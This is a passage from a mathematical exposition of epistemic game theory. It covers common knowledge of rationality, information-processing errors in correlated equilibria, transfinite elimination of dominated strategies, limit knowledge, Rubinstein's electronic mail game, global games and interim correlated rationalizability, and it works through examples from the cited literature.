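Suppose that strong rationality is common knowledge, and that at some reachable state ω the players choose a profile that is inferior in the first round. Some player then has an alternative that is better at ω and never worse at the states the player considers possible. Because ω is one of those states, the player is not strongly rational there, which contradicts the assumption. So the profiles at all reachable states survive the first round. The same argument applies to the second round, and so on.

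For the converse, we reuse the earlier construction, which has one state for each surviving profile and in which players know only their own choices. If a player were not strongly rational at some state, an alternative would be better at one of the linked states and never worse at the others. The profile at the state where the alternative is better would then be inferior, so it could not have survived.

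The first half of the proof fails if players can rule out the actual state, because the alternative strategy may be better only at that state. Strict dominance avoids this problem because a dominating strategy is better at every state, whichever states the player considers possible.

In Bonanno's game, common belief in strong rationality allows all nine profiles. For example, (C, f) occurs if Ann expects e and plays C, which ties with B as her best reply, while Bob expects A and plays f. Ann can explain e by thinking that Bob expects A. Anyone can explain A by thinking that Ann expects d, and d by thinking that Bob expects A, so the explanation repeats. Ann and Bob are strongly rational at every step, but each is wrong about what the other will do.

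Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, show that people who satisfy negative introspection always believe that their own beliefs are correct, even when they are not. Thinking harder about their own beliefs would therefore not help them notice a mistake.

The matching procedure for common belief deletes strategies instead of profiles. A strategy is *Börgers-dominated* if, for every set of remaining opposing strategies the player might consider possible, some alternative is at least as good against all of them and better against at least one. Bonanno and Tsakas (2017) prove in *Qualitative analysis of common belief of rationality in strategic-form games* that repeatedly deleting such strategies leaves no more than ordinary elimination does, and that deleting inferior profiles leaves no more than either. According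 to *Common belief of weak-dominance rationality in strategic-form games*, deleting inferior profiles requires beliefs to be true, but deleting Börgers-dominated strategies does not.

The first half of the proof assumes only that players never rule out the actual state, so it holds without partitions. Watson meets this condition, so overlooking evidence as he does would not allow any additional strategy profiles, though false beliefs would.

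### A bet that both players like

The comparison so far has allowed players to have any priors. If they must share one, even errors that respect truth make a difference. *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures* (Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos, 1992) studies this using *generalized correlated equilibria*, in which each player has a prior and a possibility set at each state. At each state, the player chooses a strategy that maximizes expected payoff after updating the prior on that set. A player who has the same possibility set at two states must choose the same strategy at both. The state does not affect payoffs directly, so players use information only to predict what others do.

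Their first example is matching pennies. Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Bob if their choices match, and Bob wins 1 from her if they don't. Ann and Bob share the prior in the table.

| State | Prior | Ann plays | Bob plays | Ann considers possible | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | heads | heads | 1 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 3/20 | heads | tails | 1, 2 | 2, 3, 6 |
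| 3 | 3/20 | heads | tails | 1, 3 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 4 | 3/20 | tails | heads | 4, 6 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 3/20 | tails | heads | 5, 6 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 6 | 1/5 | tails | tails | 6 | 2, 3, 6 |

Bob's information is partitional. He always assigns probability 3/5 to winning, so his expected payoff is 1/5. Ann's information satisfies truth and positive introspection, but at state 2 she does not notice that she could rule out state 2 if state 1 were actual. She assigns probability 4/7 to a match, so she expects a payoff of 1/7. At states 1 and 6 she is certain of winning and expects a payoff of 1.

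Both players therefore expect to gain at every state. With partitions and a common prior, each would always expect exactly 0. Ann is mistaken, since they match only two times in five and she loses 1/5 on average. The example needs states 2 and 3 to be separate. If we merged them, Ann would assign a match a probability of only 2/5 at the merged state, and heads would no longer be her best reply. When they are separate, she weighs state 1, where the players match, against only one of them at a time.

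### Turning possibility sets into types

Brandenburger and colleagues prove that we can replace any generalized correlated equilibrium with one in which the players have partitions but may have different priors. In the new model, a state is a list (R_1, …, R_n) of possibility sets, one for each player. Player i knows R_i but not the rest of the list, so R_i acts as a type. This type plays whatever player i played when R_i was their possibility set, and it assigns the others' types the probabilities

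q_i(R_−i | R_i) = π_i({ω : P_j(ω) = R_j for every j ≠ i} | R_i).

Here π_i is player i's original prior. The formula sums the probabilities, conditional on R_i, of all states at which the other players have the possibility sets listed in R_−i. Each type can have any positive prior probability, since only the conditional probabilities affect choices.

In matching pennies, Ann's type {1, 2} gives probability 4/7 to Bob's type {1, 4, 5}, who plays heads, and 3/7 to his type {2, 3, 6}, who plays tails. Her probabilities for his strategies are the same as before, so each of her possible actions has the same expected payoff. But Bob's type {1, 4, 5} is certain that Ann is not of type {1, 2}. No common prior that gives both types positive probability could produce both beliefs, so Ann's error in processing information has become a disagreement about probabilities.

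The same construction works if players also make mistakes when updating their priors, because we can give the types whatever probabilities the players end up with.

In the new model, every type chooses a best reply to its beliefs about the others' types, so everyone is rational at every state and rationality is common knowledge. All the strategies are therefore rationalizable. This also follows from the original model, where each strategy is a best reply to a belief about strategies that others play at some state, so the strategies form a best reply set. Conversely, partitions with different priors already allow every rationalizable strategy, by the result on a posteriori equilibria. Errors in processing information therefore produce no strategies or expected payoffs that different priors could not.

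### Turning different priors into errors

In the other direction, Brandenburger and colleagues start with players who have partitions and different priors, and replace these with errors and a common prior. They make one copy of every state for each player. Whichever copy is actual, Ann considers possible only the copies labelled "Ann" of states in her original cell, and Bob does the same with copies labelled "Bob". The common prior gives each player's set of copies the same total probability and divides it according to that player's old prior. When Ann updates the common prior on her possibility set, she therefore gets the same beliefs as before.

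For each player's own decisions in these games, errors and different priors are therefore interchangeable. Brandenburger and colleagues suggest that this justifies using different priors in economic models, because they can represent the bounded rationality of people who started with the same prior. This argument seems weaker than the mathematics, because the errors are tailored to produce the required beliefs and nothing suggests that people make errors of that kind. The construction also satisfies positive introspection but not truth, since Ann rules out the actual state whenever it is one of Bob's copies.

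Milder errors cannot reproduce every difference in priors. Both players in matching pennies can be certain of winning if their priors differ, but not if they have a common prior and truth holds, because each would then have to win at every state with positive probability.

### How often players choose each combination

Under a common prior, errors can change the probabilities of combinations without adding new strategies. In matching pennies with partitions, each of the four combinations must have probability 1/4. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that if players instead satisfy truth and positive introspection and know their own choices, the four combinations can have any positive probabilities.

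To see why, consider how often Bob plays heads when Ann does. With partitions, this frequency is an average of her beliefs on the occasions when she plays heads, and each of those beliefs must give heads at least 1/2. Without partitions, some of the weights in the average can be negative. In the example, Bob plays heads on only 2/5 of these occasions, and

2/5 = 7/10 × 4/7 + 7/10 × 4/7 − 2/5 × 1.

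The first two terms come from Ann's sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the last term corrects for counting state 1 twice. Negative weights are also why Ann could accept losing bets when she ignored bad reports. If every player is positively balanced, errors do not change the possible probabilities.

### Errors that help everyone

Errors can also make all the players better off. In another example, Ann picks the row, Bob picks left or right, and Carol picks X or Y. Payoffs are listed in the order Ann, Bob, Carol.

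| | X, left | X, right | Y, left | Y, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **up** | 0, 8, 0 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 |
| **down** | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 8, 0, 0 |

Ann and Bob would both like Ann to play up and Bob to play right, which gives each of them 3. But if Ann expects Bob to play right, she will switch to down unless she gives X a probability of at least 5/8. If Bob expects Ann to play up, he will switch to left unless he gives Y a probability of at least 5/8. With partitions and a common prior, they cannot always hold these opposite beliefs, and Brandenburger and colleagues report that Ann then always plays down and Bob always plays left, which gives each of them 1.

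Errors can keep all three players' payoffs at 3. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and Carol plays X at states 1 and 2 and Y at states 3 and 4. Ann never rules out states 1 and 2. At either of them she considers only those two possible, and at state 3 or 4 she also considers the actual state possible. She therefore always gives X a probability of at least 2/3. If Bob makes the same error about states 3 and 4, he always gives Y a probability of at least 2/3. Ann then keeps playing up, Bob keeps playing right, and all three players get 3 at every state.

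### Would players correct their errors?

Brandenburger and colleagues consider two interpretations of these equilibria. Under one, the whole model is common knowledge, including the possibility sets, and the players know that they make errors but can do nothing about them. But in matching pennies, Ann could use this knowledge. At state 2 she could reason that she would have ruled out state 2 if the actual state were state 1. Since she has not ruled it out, she would conclude that state 2 is actual and that Bob is playing tails, and she would switch to tails herself. Brandenburger and colleagues do not find this interpretation compelling.

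They prefer to assume that players are unaware of their own possibility sets and take information at face value. They point out that newspaper readers rarely ask how an article would have read if the facts had been different. Fukuda makes the idea of face value precise. Without negative introspection, players may be certain of what they believe but not of what they fail to believe, and Ann would need to be certain of what she fails to believe to correct her mistake.

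This interpretation still assumes that Ann knows what Bob would do at each state. That may seem strange, since she understands how his choices depend on the state but not how her own information does. Brandenburger and colleagues reply that models of a single decision maker who processes information badly likewise assume that the person knows the consequences of acting in each state. The assumption about Ann is also trivial in Aumann's approach, because a state specifies everyone's choices.

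The objection does not apply to the type model. In that model, Ann's 4/7 is a belief her type holds about Bob's type, and she can know every type's beliefs without having a reason to revise her own. The translation preserves her choices and expected payoffs but removes the evidence that she has made a mistake.

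## Are all finite orders enough in infinite models and games?

In finite models and games, the set of states where an event is mutual knowledge stops shrinking after finitely many orders, and the elimination of strategies stops after finitely many rounds. In infinite ones, both processes may continue forever. An event is still common knowledge if it is mutual knowledge at every finite order. But the finite orders may not describe everything that people know about one another, and the finite rounds may leave strategies that nobody can choose under common knowledge of rationality.

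### Knowing infinitely many things at once

Suppose E is mutual knowledge of every finite order. If people could fail to know this, common knowledge would seem to need a further order after all the finite ones, and perhaps more after that.

In possibility models they cannot fail to know it. Let E_1, E_2, … be any events. Agent i knows their intersection at ω if P_i(ω) lies inside it. A set lies inside an intersection exactly when it lies inside each of the intersecting events, so

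K_i(E_1 ∩ E_2 ∩ …) = K_i E_1 ∩ K_i E_2 ∩ …

The same holds for "everyone knows". Applying it to common knowledge gives

K^1(CK E) = K^2 E ∩ K^3 E ∩ K^4 E ∩ …

This event contains CK E, which is the intersection of the same events and K^1 E. So whenever E is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. In a partitional model, K^2 E lies inside K^1 E, so applying "everyone knows" to CK E gives exactly CK E.

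This proof needs possibility sets. Suppose instead that Ann knows an event if some sufficiently accurate measurement would establish it. If a rod is exactly one metre long, she knows for every n that its length is within 1/n metres of one metre. But no measurement would show that it is exactly one metre long, so she knows each of these events without knowing their intersection. In 2004, Johan van Benthem and Darko Sarenac used topological models of knowledge to show that the iterated and fixed-point definitions of common knowledge can differ. Bach and Cabessa (2011), in *Common knowledge and limit knowledge*, cite this result and an earlier model of Barwise's in which the two definitions also differ.

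### Knowledge that no finite order describes

Knowledge does not distribute over unions in the same way. Ann can know that a coin landed heads or tails without knowing which. In a partitional model, the event that E is not common knowledge is the union of the events that mutual knowledge of E fails at order 1, at order 2, and so on. So Ann may know that E is not common knowledge without knowing any particular order at which mutual knowledge fails.

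For example, suppose that Bob and Carol have either common knowledge of E or mutual knowledge of it up to some finite order. We can represent the finite cases by a row of states 0, 1, 2, …, where E is false only at 0, and where links between neighbours belong alternately to Bob and Carol. A separate state, from which Bob and Carol have no links to any other, represents common knowledge. Compare two situations:

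- Ann considers all the states in the row possible, but not the separate state.
- Ann considers all the states in the row possible, and the separate state as well.

Ann knows that Bob and Carol lack common knowledge only if she can rule out the separate state. But whether she can rule it out makes no difference to which statements of finite order are true. For any order n, the same statements up to order n are true at the separate state as at any state far enough along the row, and Ann considers such states possible in both situations.

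According to Heifetz and Samet, Ronald Fagin and colleagues published the first example of this kind in 1991, with three people. Heifetz and Samet proved in 1998 that two people are enough, and that new distinctions can keep appearing for as long as we like. They measure how long with *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal comes after all of 0, 1, 2, …, then there is a next one, and so on. An ordinal above 0 with no immediate predecessor, such as the first infinite one, is a *limit ordinal*.

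In their construction, a coin shows heads or tails, and each of two players is either sober or drunk at each stage. The stages run up to any ordinal we choose. Each player knows at which stages they themselves were sober. A player who is sober at stage 0 knows how the coin landed. A player who is sober at stage 1 knows whether the other was sober at stage 0, and therefore whether the other knows how the coin landed. Later finite stages work the same way.

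No player can stay sober forever, so each reaches a finite stage from which they are drunk at every later finite stage. A player who is sober at the first infinite stage knows whether the other's final run of drunk stages began at an even or an odd stage. They could not have learned this at any finite stage, because a player whose own final run has begun cannot rule out that the other stayed sober longer and then started drinking at an even stage, or at an odd one. Being sober at the infinite stage therefore gives a player new information, which the other player may or may not know about at the next stage. The same happens at every later limit ordinal.

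Standard probabilistic hierarchies include only finite orders of belief. In the example with Bob and Carol, suppose that Ann assigns probabilities to the states. Her probability that their mutual knowledge reaches at least order n falls as n grows, and its limit is her probability that they have common knowledge. Her finite-order beliefs therefore determine whether she is certain that they lack it. This follows from *countable additivity*, which says that the probability that one of a sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The construction of belief hierarchies described earlier also relies on countable additivity, and it needs some topological conditions on the set of basic facts. Heifetz and Samet showed in 1996 that the results can fail without those conditions.

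Ann may give common knowledge probability zero without being able to rule it out. Knowledge hierarchies distinguish between giving an event probability zero and ruling it out, which probabilities alone cannot do. This distinction does not matter for players who maximize expected payoffs, because only the probabilities affect which strategy is best. Infinite games cause problems for a different reason.

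### A strategy that survives every finite round

*Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi, 2026) gives a simple example. Ann chooses 1 or a number from the sequence 0, 2/3, 4/5, 6/7, …, and Bob chooses 1 or a number from the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, …. Each gets the smaller of the two numbers, except that both get nothing if both choose 1.

The first round removes only Ann's 0, because it always gives her nothing, while 2/3 gives her at least 1/2. Bob's 1/2 was as good as anything else against 0, but once 0 is gone, 3/4 dominates 1/2, so the second round removes it. The third round removes Ann's 2/3, the fourth removes Bob's 3/4, and so on. Every number below 1 disappears in some finite round, but 1 survives all of these rounds because it is a best reply to any smaller number that remains.

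After all the finite rounds, each player has only the strategy 1 left. If both choose it, they get nothing, but Ann would get 2/3 by choosing 2/3 instead. So one more round removes 1 for both players, and no strategies remain.

Common knowledge of rationality is therefore impossible in this game. If it held at some state, the players could choose only 1 at the reachable states, since every other number is eliminated in some finite round. Each would then know that the other chooses 1, which would make choosing 1 irrational. Yet for every finite n, there is a model in which Ann chooses 1 and both players are rational at every state within n links. She only has to expect Bob to choose a number high enough to survive n rounds.

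This is consistent with the result that common knowledge consists of all the finite orders together. Common knowledge requires every order to hold at the same state, but to survive every round a strategy needs only a suitable state for each n, and these states may belong to different models.

Barton Lipman identified this gap in 1994, using a more complicated two-player game in which players can hold probabilistic beliefs about each other's strategies. As Chen, Long and Luo (2007) explain in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games*, Lipman also showed how to close it by removing strategies that are never best replies until none are left, continuing past the finite rounds if necessary.

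Apt, in *The Many Faces of Rationalizability*, points out that the problem does not arise in the games Bernheim studied, which have compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs. If a strategy in such a game survives every finite round, then for each n it is a best reply to some belief about strategies that survive n rounds. Because the strategy sets are compact, some sequence of these beliefs converges to a limit that gives probability only to strategies that survive every round. Because payoffs are continuous, the strategy is still a best reply to that limit. This last step fails in Crescenzi's game, where choosing 1 is a best reply to numbers as close to 1 as we like, but not to 1 itself, because the payoff drops to zero there.

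The finite rounds of elimination may not be enough, even if players have a best reply to everything they might expect. In an example of Apt's, Ann wants to name a whole number one higher than Bob's, Bob wants to name the same number as Ann, and Carol's payoff is always zero. Suppose that each player is certain of what the others will do. Elimination then removes the numbers from the lowest up, so each of Ann's and Bob's choices goes in some finite round. After all the finite rounds, Carol still has all her strategies, but Ann and Bob have no choices left for her to expect, so a further round removes her strategies too.

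### Continuing past the finite rounds

*Transfinite elimination* is elimination with rounds numbered by ordinals. Let G_0 be the whole game. Removing dominated strategies from G_r leaves G_(r+1). If λ is a limit ordinal, G_λ contains the strategies that survive in G_r for every r below λ:

G_λ = the intersection of all G_r with r < λ.

The process ends when nothing more can go. It must end, because each round before then uses up at least one strategy.

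Eliminating dominated choices can take uncountably many rounds. Chen and colleagues arrange the numbers from 0 to 1 in an unusual order, in which every non-empty set of them has a first member and 1 comes last. Two players each choose a number. Choosing 1 guarantees a payoff of 1. Any other number gives a payoff of 2 if it comes later in the order than the opponent's number, and 0 otherwise. In the first round, 1 dominates only the first number in the order, which always gives 0. Once that number is removed, the next one always gives 0 too. Each round removes only one of the uncountably many numbers, until both players are left with 1.

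The link between elimination and common knowledge of rationality still holds under this extension. As in the finite case, the strategies that players choose at the reachable states justify one another, so none of them can be eliminated first. If elimination removed any of them, there would be a first stage at which one was missing, because every nonempty collection of ordinals has a first member. That stage could not be a limit stage, because a strategy is missing there only if it was missing at an earlier stage. It could not come right after an ordinary round either, because such a round removes none of these strategies while all of them remain.

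Apt and Zvesper (2018), in *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, prove a general version that also covers common belief if the players are in fact rational. It applies to any *monotonic* standard of rationality, meaning that a strategy that meets the standard still meets it when the opponents have more strategies available. For the converse, they construct a model with a state for every combination of strategies. At each surviving combination, every player considers all the surviving combinations possible. Each surviving strategy meets the standard given the strategies that survive, so rationality is common knowledge at these states.

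Chen and colleagues prove that, in games with any number of players and any strategy sets, players can choose a combination of strategies under common knowledge of rationality exactly when it survives transfinite elimination of strictly dominated strategies. As in Bonanno's first probability-free test, a choice is irrational only if the player knows that some other strategy would do better. If the game has a Nash equilibrium, at least one combination survives.

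### Can a removed strategy still dominate?

In Crescenzi's game, the final round removes the strategy 1 by comparing it with strategies already eliminated. Crescenzi calls elimination *universal* if it allows such comparisons and *nested* if it compares strategies only with those that remain. Nested elimination stops with both players choosing 1.

The universal version fits the idea of common knowledge of rationality better. As Chen and colleagues explain, each round should narrow what players believe about their opponents without removing any of their own options. In an example of Apt's, two firms each set a price above 0 and up to 100. If the cheaper firm charges p, it sells 100 − p units at no cost, and firms that charge the same price share the sales. A firm that is certain its rival will charge a particular price above 50 does best by charging 50. If that price is 50 or less, the firm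 has no best reply, because however slightly it undercuts the rival, it would earn more by undercutting by less. So the first round leaves both firms with only 50. A nested procedure stops there. But a firm that expects its rival to charge 50 would rather charge 49, and it can still do so even though the first round removed 49.

Apt and Zvesper show that common knowledge of rationality may not rule out any choices if the definition of rationality itself is restricted in the nested way. Suppose everyone knows exactly what everyone will choose, and players compare their strategies only with those they think they might play. Each player then has no alternative to compare with, so every choice counts as rational.

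The result of nested elimination can also depend on the order of removal. Suppose Ann alone chooses a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Larger numbers dominate smaller ones and there is no largest, so every number is dominated. If the first round removes every number except 1/2, or every number except 1/3, nested elimination stops with that number left. Universal elimination goes on to remove it. The result of universal elimination never depends on the order, because a strategy dominated now will still be dominated when the opponents have fewer strategies, so a later round can make any removal that an earlier one skipped.

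The number left over in the nested version looks like an equilibrium of the remaining game but is not an equilibrium of the original. *Pathologies of iterated strict dominance revisited* (2025) finds that a more restrictive, "bounded" form of elimination reduces the problem of spurious equilibria but does not affect the problem of order.

Crescenzi's main result is that nested and universal elimination always end with the same strategies exactly when every possible end point of nested elimination is *completely bounded*. The result considers only dominance by single strategies, not mixtures. What remains of a game is completely bounded if, whenever any strategy dominates a remaining strategy, some undominated strategy also dominates that remaining strategy. An undominated strategy cannot have been eliminated in an earlier round, when the opponents had more strategies, so it is still available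 to dominate others. If every intermediate stage is also completely bounded, the two procedures allow the same removals at every stage.

These conditions hold in all finite games, and in games with compact strategy sets where a player's payoff never drops suddenly at the limit of a sequence of that player's own strategies. They also hold in *quasisupermodular* games, in which, roughly, higher choices by others make a player's own higher choices more attractive. *Iterated elimination procedures* (Luo, Qian and Qu, 2019) gives a weak monotonicity condition for elimination procedures in general, under which the order of elimination does not affect the result.

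Nested elimination can stop too early even when the order of elimination makes no difference. This happens in Crescenzi's game, where only one strategy can be eliminated at a time and so only one order is possible. Complete boundedness does not limit the number of rounds either. The game that needs uncountably many rounds is completely bounded, because 1 is never dominated and dominates every number that has to be eliminated. Guaranteeing that the finite rounds are enough requires a stronger condition, such as compactness with continuous payoffs.

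### Limit knowledge

Bach and Cabessa propose a different way to go beyond the finite orders. They consider the limit of the sequence K^1 E, K^2 E, K^3 E and so on, rather than its intersection. The limit depends on a *topology* on the set of events, which specifies which events count as close to one another. If the sequence has exactly one limit, that limit is the event that E is *limit knowledge*.

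In a partitional model, each event in the sequence contains the next. If the sequence stops shrinking, as it must when there are finitely many states, common knowledge is always a limit. That limit is unique under any topology that separates different events. The two concepts can therefore differ only if the sequence shrinks for ever.

In Bach and Cabessa's example, the states are 0, 1, 2, … and E is false only at 0. Alice's and Bob's links connect the even numbers in one infinite chain that starts at 0, and never connect an even number to an odd one. Each successive order of mutual knowledge fails at one more even number, so E is common knowledge at exactly the odd numbers.

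Suppose two events count as close if they contain the same states up to some large number. The sequence then converges to the set of odd numbers, and limit knowledge is the same as common knowledge. The two also coincide in any partitional model with states numbered this way, because a state that drops out of the sequence never returns. But Bach and Cabessa change the topology by swapping the set of even numbers with the set of odd numbers and leaving every other event where it was. The new topology is just as well behaved mathematically, but the sequence now converges to the set of even numbers. E is therefore limit knowledge at exactly the states where it is not common knowledge, including the one where it is false.

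Bach and Cabessa also apply the idea to a four-player game. Alice and Bob choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and receive x(1 − x − y) and y(1 − x − y). Infinitely many rounds of elimination leave each of them only the choice 1/3. Claire and Donald have two strategies each, and strict dominance removes none of them. In their model, common knowledge of rationality therefore allows four combinations. With a suitable topology, limit knowledge of rationality allows only one of these, in which Claire and Donald also avoid weakly dominated strategies.

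A different topology could have picked out something else. Bach and Cabessa prove that if mutual knowledge of rationality keeps shrinking forever, then for any solution concept, some topology makes limit knowledge of rationality lead only to choices that the concept allows. This seems a weakness, because the topology makes the selection, rather than the players' knowledge of rationality. Bach and Cabessa suggest concentrating on topologies that reflect how people reason. For example, Alice might treat "it is cloudy" as close to "it is raining" and stay at home in either case. Without an independent reason of this kind for choosing a topology, limit knowledge cannot justify one prediction over another.

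## How can a distant state in a chain decide what players do now?

In the number riddle, the pair (1,0) limited what Alice and Bob knew about each other at (5,6), although both could rule it out. In some games, a state this remote also determines what the players do. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the best-known example. Its players may know to the thousandth order that a risky action would benefit them if both took it, and still neither takes it.

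### The electronic mail game

Ann and Bob each choose between a safe action and a risky one, in one of two possible games. The payoffs below, with Ann's listed first, come from *Rubinstein's Proof* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| | Ordinary game, Bob safe | Ordinary game, Bob risky | Rare game, Bob safe | Rare game, Bob risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann safe** | 2, 2 | 0, −4 | 0, 0 | 0, −4 |
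| **Ann risky** | −4, 0 | 0, 0 | −4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the ordinary game, which has probability 0.51, the two players do best if both play safe. In the rare game, they do best if both take the risk. A player who takes the risk alone loses 4 in either game.

Only Ann learns which game it is. If it is the rare one, her computer automatically sends Bob a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent, and chooses an action.

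Write (m, n) for the state in which Ann's computer has sent m messages and Bob's has sent n.

| State | Game | Probability | Who cannot tell it from the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | ordinary | 0.51 | Bob |
| (1, 0) | rare | 0.49ε | Ann |
| (1, 1) | rare | 0.49(1 − ε)ε | Bob |
| (2, 1) | rare | 0.49(1 − ε)²ε | Ann |
| (2, 2) | rare | 0.49(1 − ε)³ε | Bob |

The states continue in a single row, and the links between them alternate between Bob's and Ann's. The shortest chain from (m, n) to (0, 0) has m + n links, so "the game is the rare one" is mutual knowledge of order m + n − 1. After 1,000 messages, it is mutual knowledge of order 999.

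If the players had common knowledge that the game is the rare one, there would be an equilibrium in which both play safe and another in which both take the risk. When they have only the messages to go on, whether they can both take the risk depends on what Ann would do in the ordinary game.

**Theorem.** In any Nash equilibrium in which Ann plays safe in the ordinary game, both players play safe however many messages they have sent.

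The proof starts at (0, 0), where Ann plays safe by assumption, and works along the row. If Bob has received nothing, he gives the ordinary game a probability of 0.51/(0.51 + 0.49ε), more than one half. Compared with playing safe, taking the risk would lower his payoff by 6 in the ordinary game and raise it by at most 2 in the rare one, so he plays safe.

Now suppose that Ann has sent t messages, where t is at least 1, and is waiting for a reply to the last. She knows that exactly one message got lost. Either it was her own last message, which had probability ε, or hers arrived and Bob's reply got lost, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that it was her own is therefore

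z = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε).

The probability z is more than one half however reliable the messages are, because Bob's reply could get lost only if her message had arrived. If ε is 0.01, z is about 0.5025.

If her own message got lost, Bob has sent only t − 1 messages, and we have already shown that he then plays safe. Taking the risk gives her at most −4z + 2(1 − z) = 2 − 6z, which is less than −1, while playing safe gives her 0. So she plays safe after sending t messages. The same calculation applies to Bob when he has sent t messages and is waiting for a reply, since if his last message got lost, Ann has sent only t. Repeating the argument for each player in turn covers every number of messages.

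This caution lowers both players' expected payoffs. Suppose they could commit in advance to a plan in which Ann takes the risk whenever the game is the rare one, and Bob takes it whenever he has received a message. With ε at 0.01, Ann would expect 1.97 and Bob 1.99, while each expects 1.02 from always playing safe. But Ann would not want to follow the plan if she received no confirmation, because Bob would then probably have received no message. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) makes this point about a similar game.

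### Elimination along the chain

The theorem needs the assumption that Ann plays safe in the ordinary game. In the encyclopedia's proof, this is her unique best response, but if Bob takes the risk, both of her actions give her 0. Playing safe is so only weakly dominant, and there is a second equilibrium in which both players always take the risk. Since each action belongs to an equilibrium for every number of messages, both are always rationalizable, and eliminating strictly dominated actions removes nothing.

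A small change in the payoffs makes the assumption unnecessary. Suppose each player gets −ε instead of 0 when both take the risk in the ordinary game. Ann then does strictly worse by taking the risk there, whatever Bob does. If we treat each number of messages as a type, elimination moves along the chain one type at a time.

| Round | Who can no longer take the risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, having sent 0 messages | Playing safe is strictly dominant. |
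| 2 | Bob, having sent 0 | The game is probably the ordinary one, where Ann plays safe. |
| 3 | Ann, having sent 1 | Bob has probably sent 0. |
| 4 | Bob, having sent 1 | Ann has probably sent 1. |
| 5 | Ann, having sent 2 | Bob has probably sent 1. |

With a larger penalty, the first round would also remove Bob's risky action when he has sent nothing. This happens in Morris and Shin's version, where two generals decide whether to attack, and an attack on a prepared enemy fails badly even if both join. After that, each round again removes one type's risky action.

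After finitely many rounds, every type has only the safe action left, but this takes more rounds for players who have sent more messages. Each round requires one more order of belief in rationality. If the players believe in each other's rationality only up to order 3, the elimination stops after four rounds, and anyone who has sent two or more messages may still take the risk.

A chain that leads to (0, 0) is not enough to make the players cautious. Taking the risk is worthwhile if the other player does so with probability at least 2/3, so safe play spreads along a link only if the player there gives more than 1/3 to types that already play safe. Suppose that Bob's computer sends no confirmations. If Ann's message arrives, a chain of two links still leads to the ordinary game. But Ann gives a probability of only ε to Bob's having heard nothing, so there is an equilibrium in which both take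 the risk. (Common p-belief takes account of these probabilities.)

Morris and Shin blame the paradox on an "artificial and foolish" way of communicating. But *Faulty Communication* shows that it also arises when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players hold public meetings that never include all of them.

### A chain of noisy signals

Similar chains arise without any messages when people judge the same quantity slightly differently. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) discusses an example that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme published in 1993, in which two players each choose between taking a risk and playing safe. If both take the risk, each gets θ. A player who takes it alone gets θ − 1, and playing safe gives 0. Playing safe is dominant if θ is below 0, and taking the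 risk is dominant if θ is above 1. If it is common knowledge that θ lies between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both players to play safe, and also for both to take the risk.

Now suppose that neither player observes θ exactly. To keep the calculation simple, let θ be equally likely to lie anywhere in a wide range, and let each player see a signal that differs from θ by up to 0.01 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. A player with signal x expects θ to be x on average, so taking the risk has an expected payoff of

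x − (the probability that the other player plays safe).

The first round removes the risky action for signals below 0. Suppose that later rounds have removed it for every signal below some c < 1/2. A player whose signal is exactly c thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower. The other therefore plays safe with probability at least 1/2, so taking the risk gives an expected payoff of at most c − 1/2, which is negative. The expected payoff is also negative for signals slightly above c, so elimination continues up to 1/2. A similar argument starts from signals above 1 and removes the safe action for every signal above 1/2.

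A player with a signal of 0.4 must therefore play safe, although neither player could have received a signal near 0. The players' signals differ by at most 0.02, so a chain starting at 0.4 needs more than 20 links to reach a signal at which playing safe is dominant, and elimination needs more than 20 rounds to work back from there to 0.4.

Economists call such models *global games*. In this one, players choose the *risk-dominant* action, the better reply to an opponent equally likely to take either action. Carlsson and van Damme concluded that we should expect this action even when θ is common knowledge.

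But the prediction depends on the kind of noise. In an example of Morris and Shin's that Weinstein and Yildiz also discuss, the players share a public forecast y of θ as well as seeing their own signals. As the noise shrinks, the signal at which players switch from safe to risky approaches the solution of

x = Φ(√π (x − y)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If y is 1/2, they switch at 1/2. If y is 1, they switch at about 0.05, and if y is 0, at about 0.95. The forecast matters this much even though each player's own signal is far more accurate, because it indicates whether the other player's signal is likely to be higher or lower than one's own.

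### Rationalizability with uncertain payoffs

To find out how general these examples are, we need a version of iterated elimination for games with uncertain payoffs. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, supply one. Each type t has a belief about θ, which now stands for anything that affects payoffs, and about the other players' types. Let R_0(t) contain all of that player's actions. An action is in R_(k+1)(t) if it is a best reply to some belief about θ, the others' types and their actions such that

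- the part of the belief that concerns θ and the others' types is the belief of t, and
- each of the others' types plays only actions that survive k rounds for that type.

The actions that survive every round are called *interim correlated rationalizable*. "Interim" means that each player evaluates actions given their type's beliefs. "Correlated" means that Ann may think Bob's action is related to θ in ways that his type does not explain.

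This freedom can seem excessive. Suppose Ann and Bob think a coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and this is common knowledge. Bob calls heads or tails and has no stake in the result. Ann can take 0.6 for certain or choose a bet that pays 1 if his call is right and nothing otherwise. If his call is independent of the coin, the bet is worth 0.5 and she should refuse it. But the definition also allows her to believe that he will call correctly, in which case she should accept.

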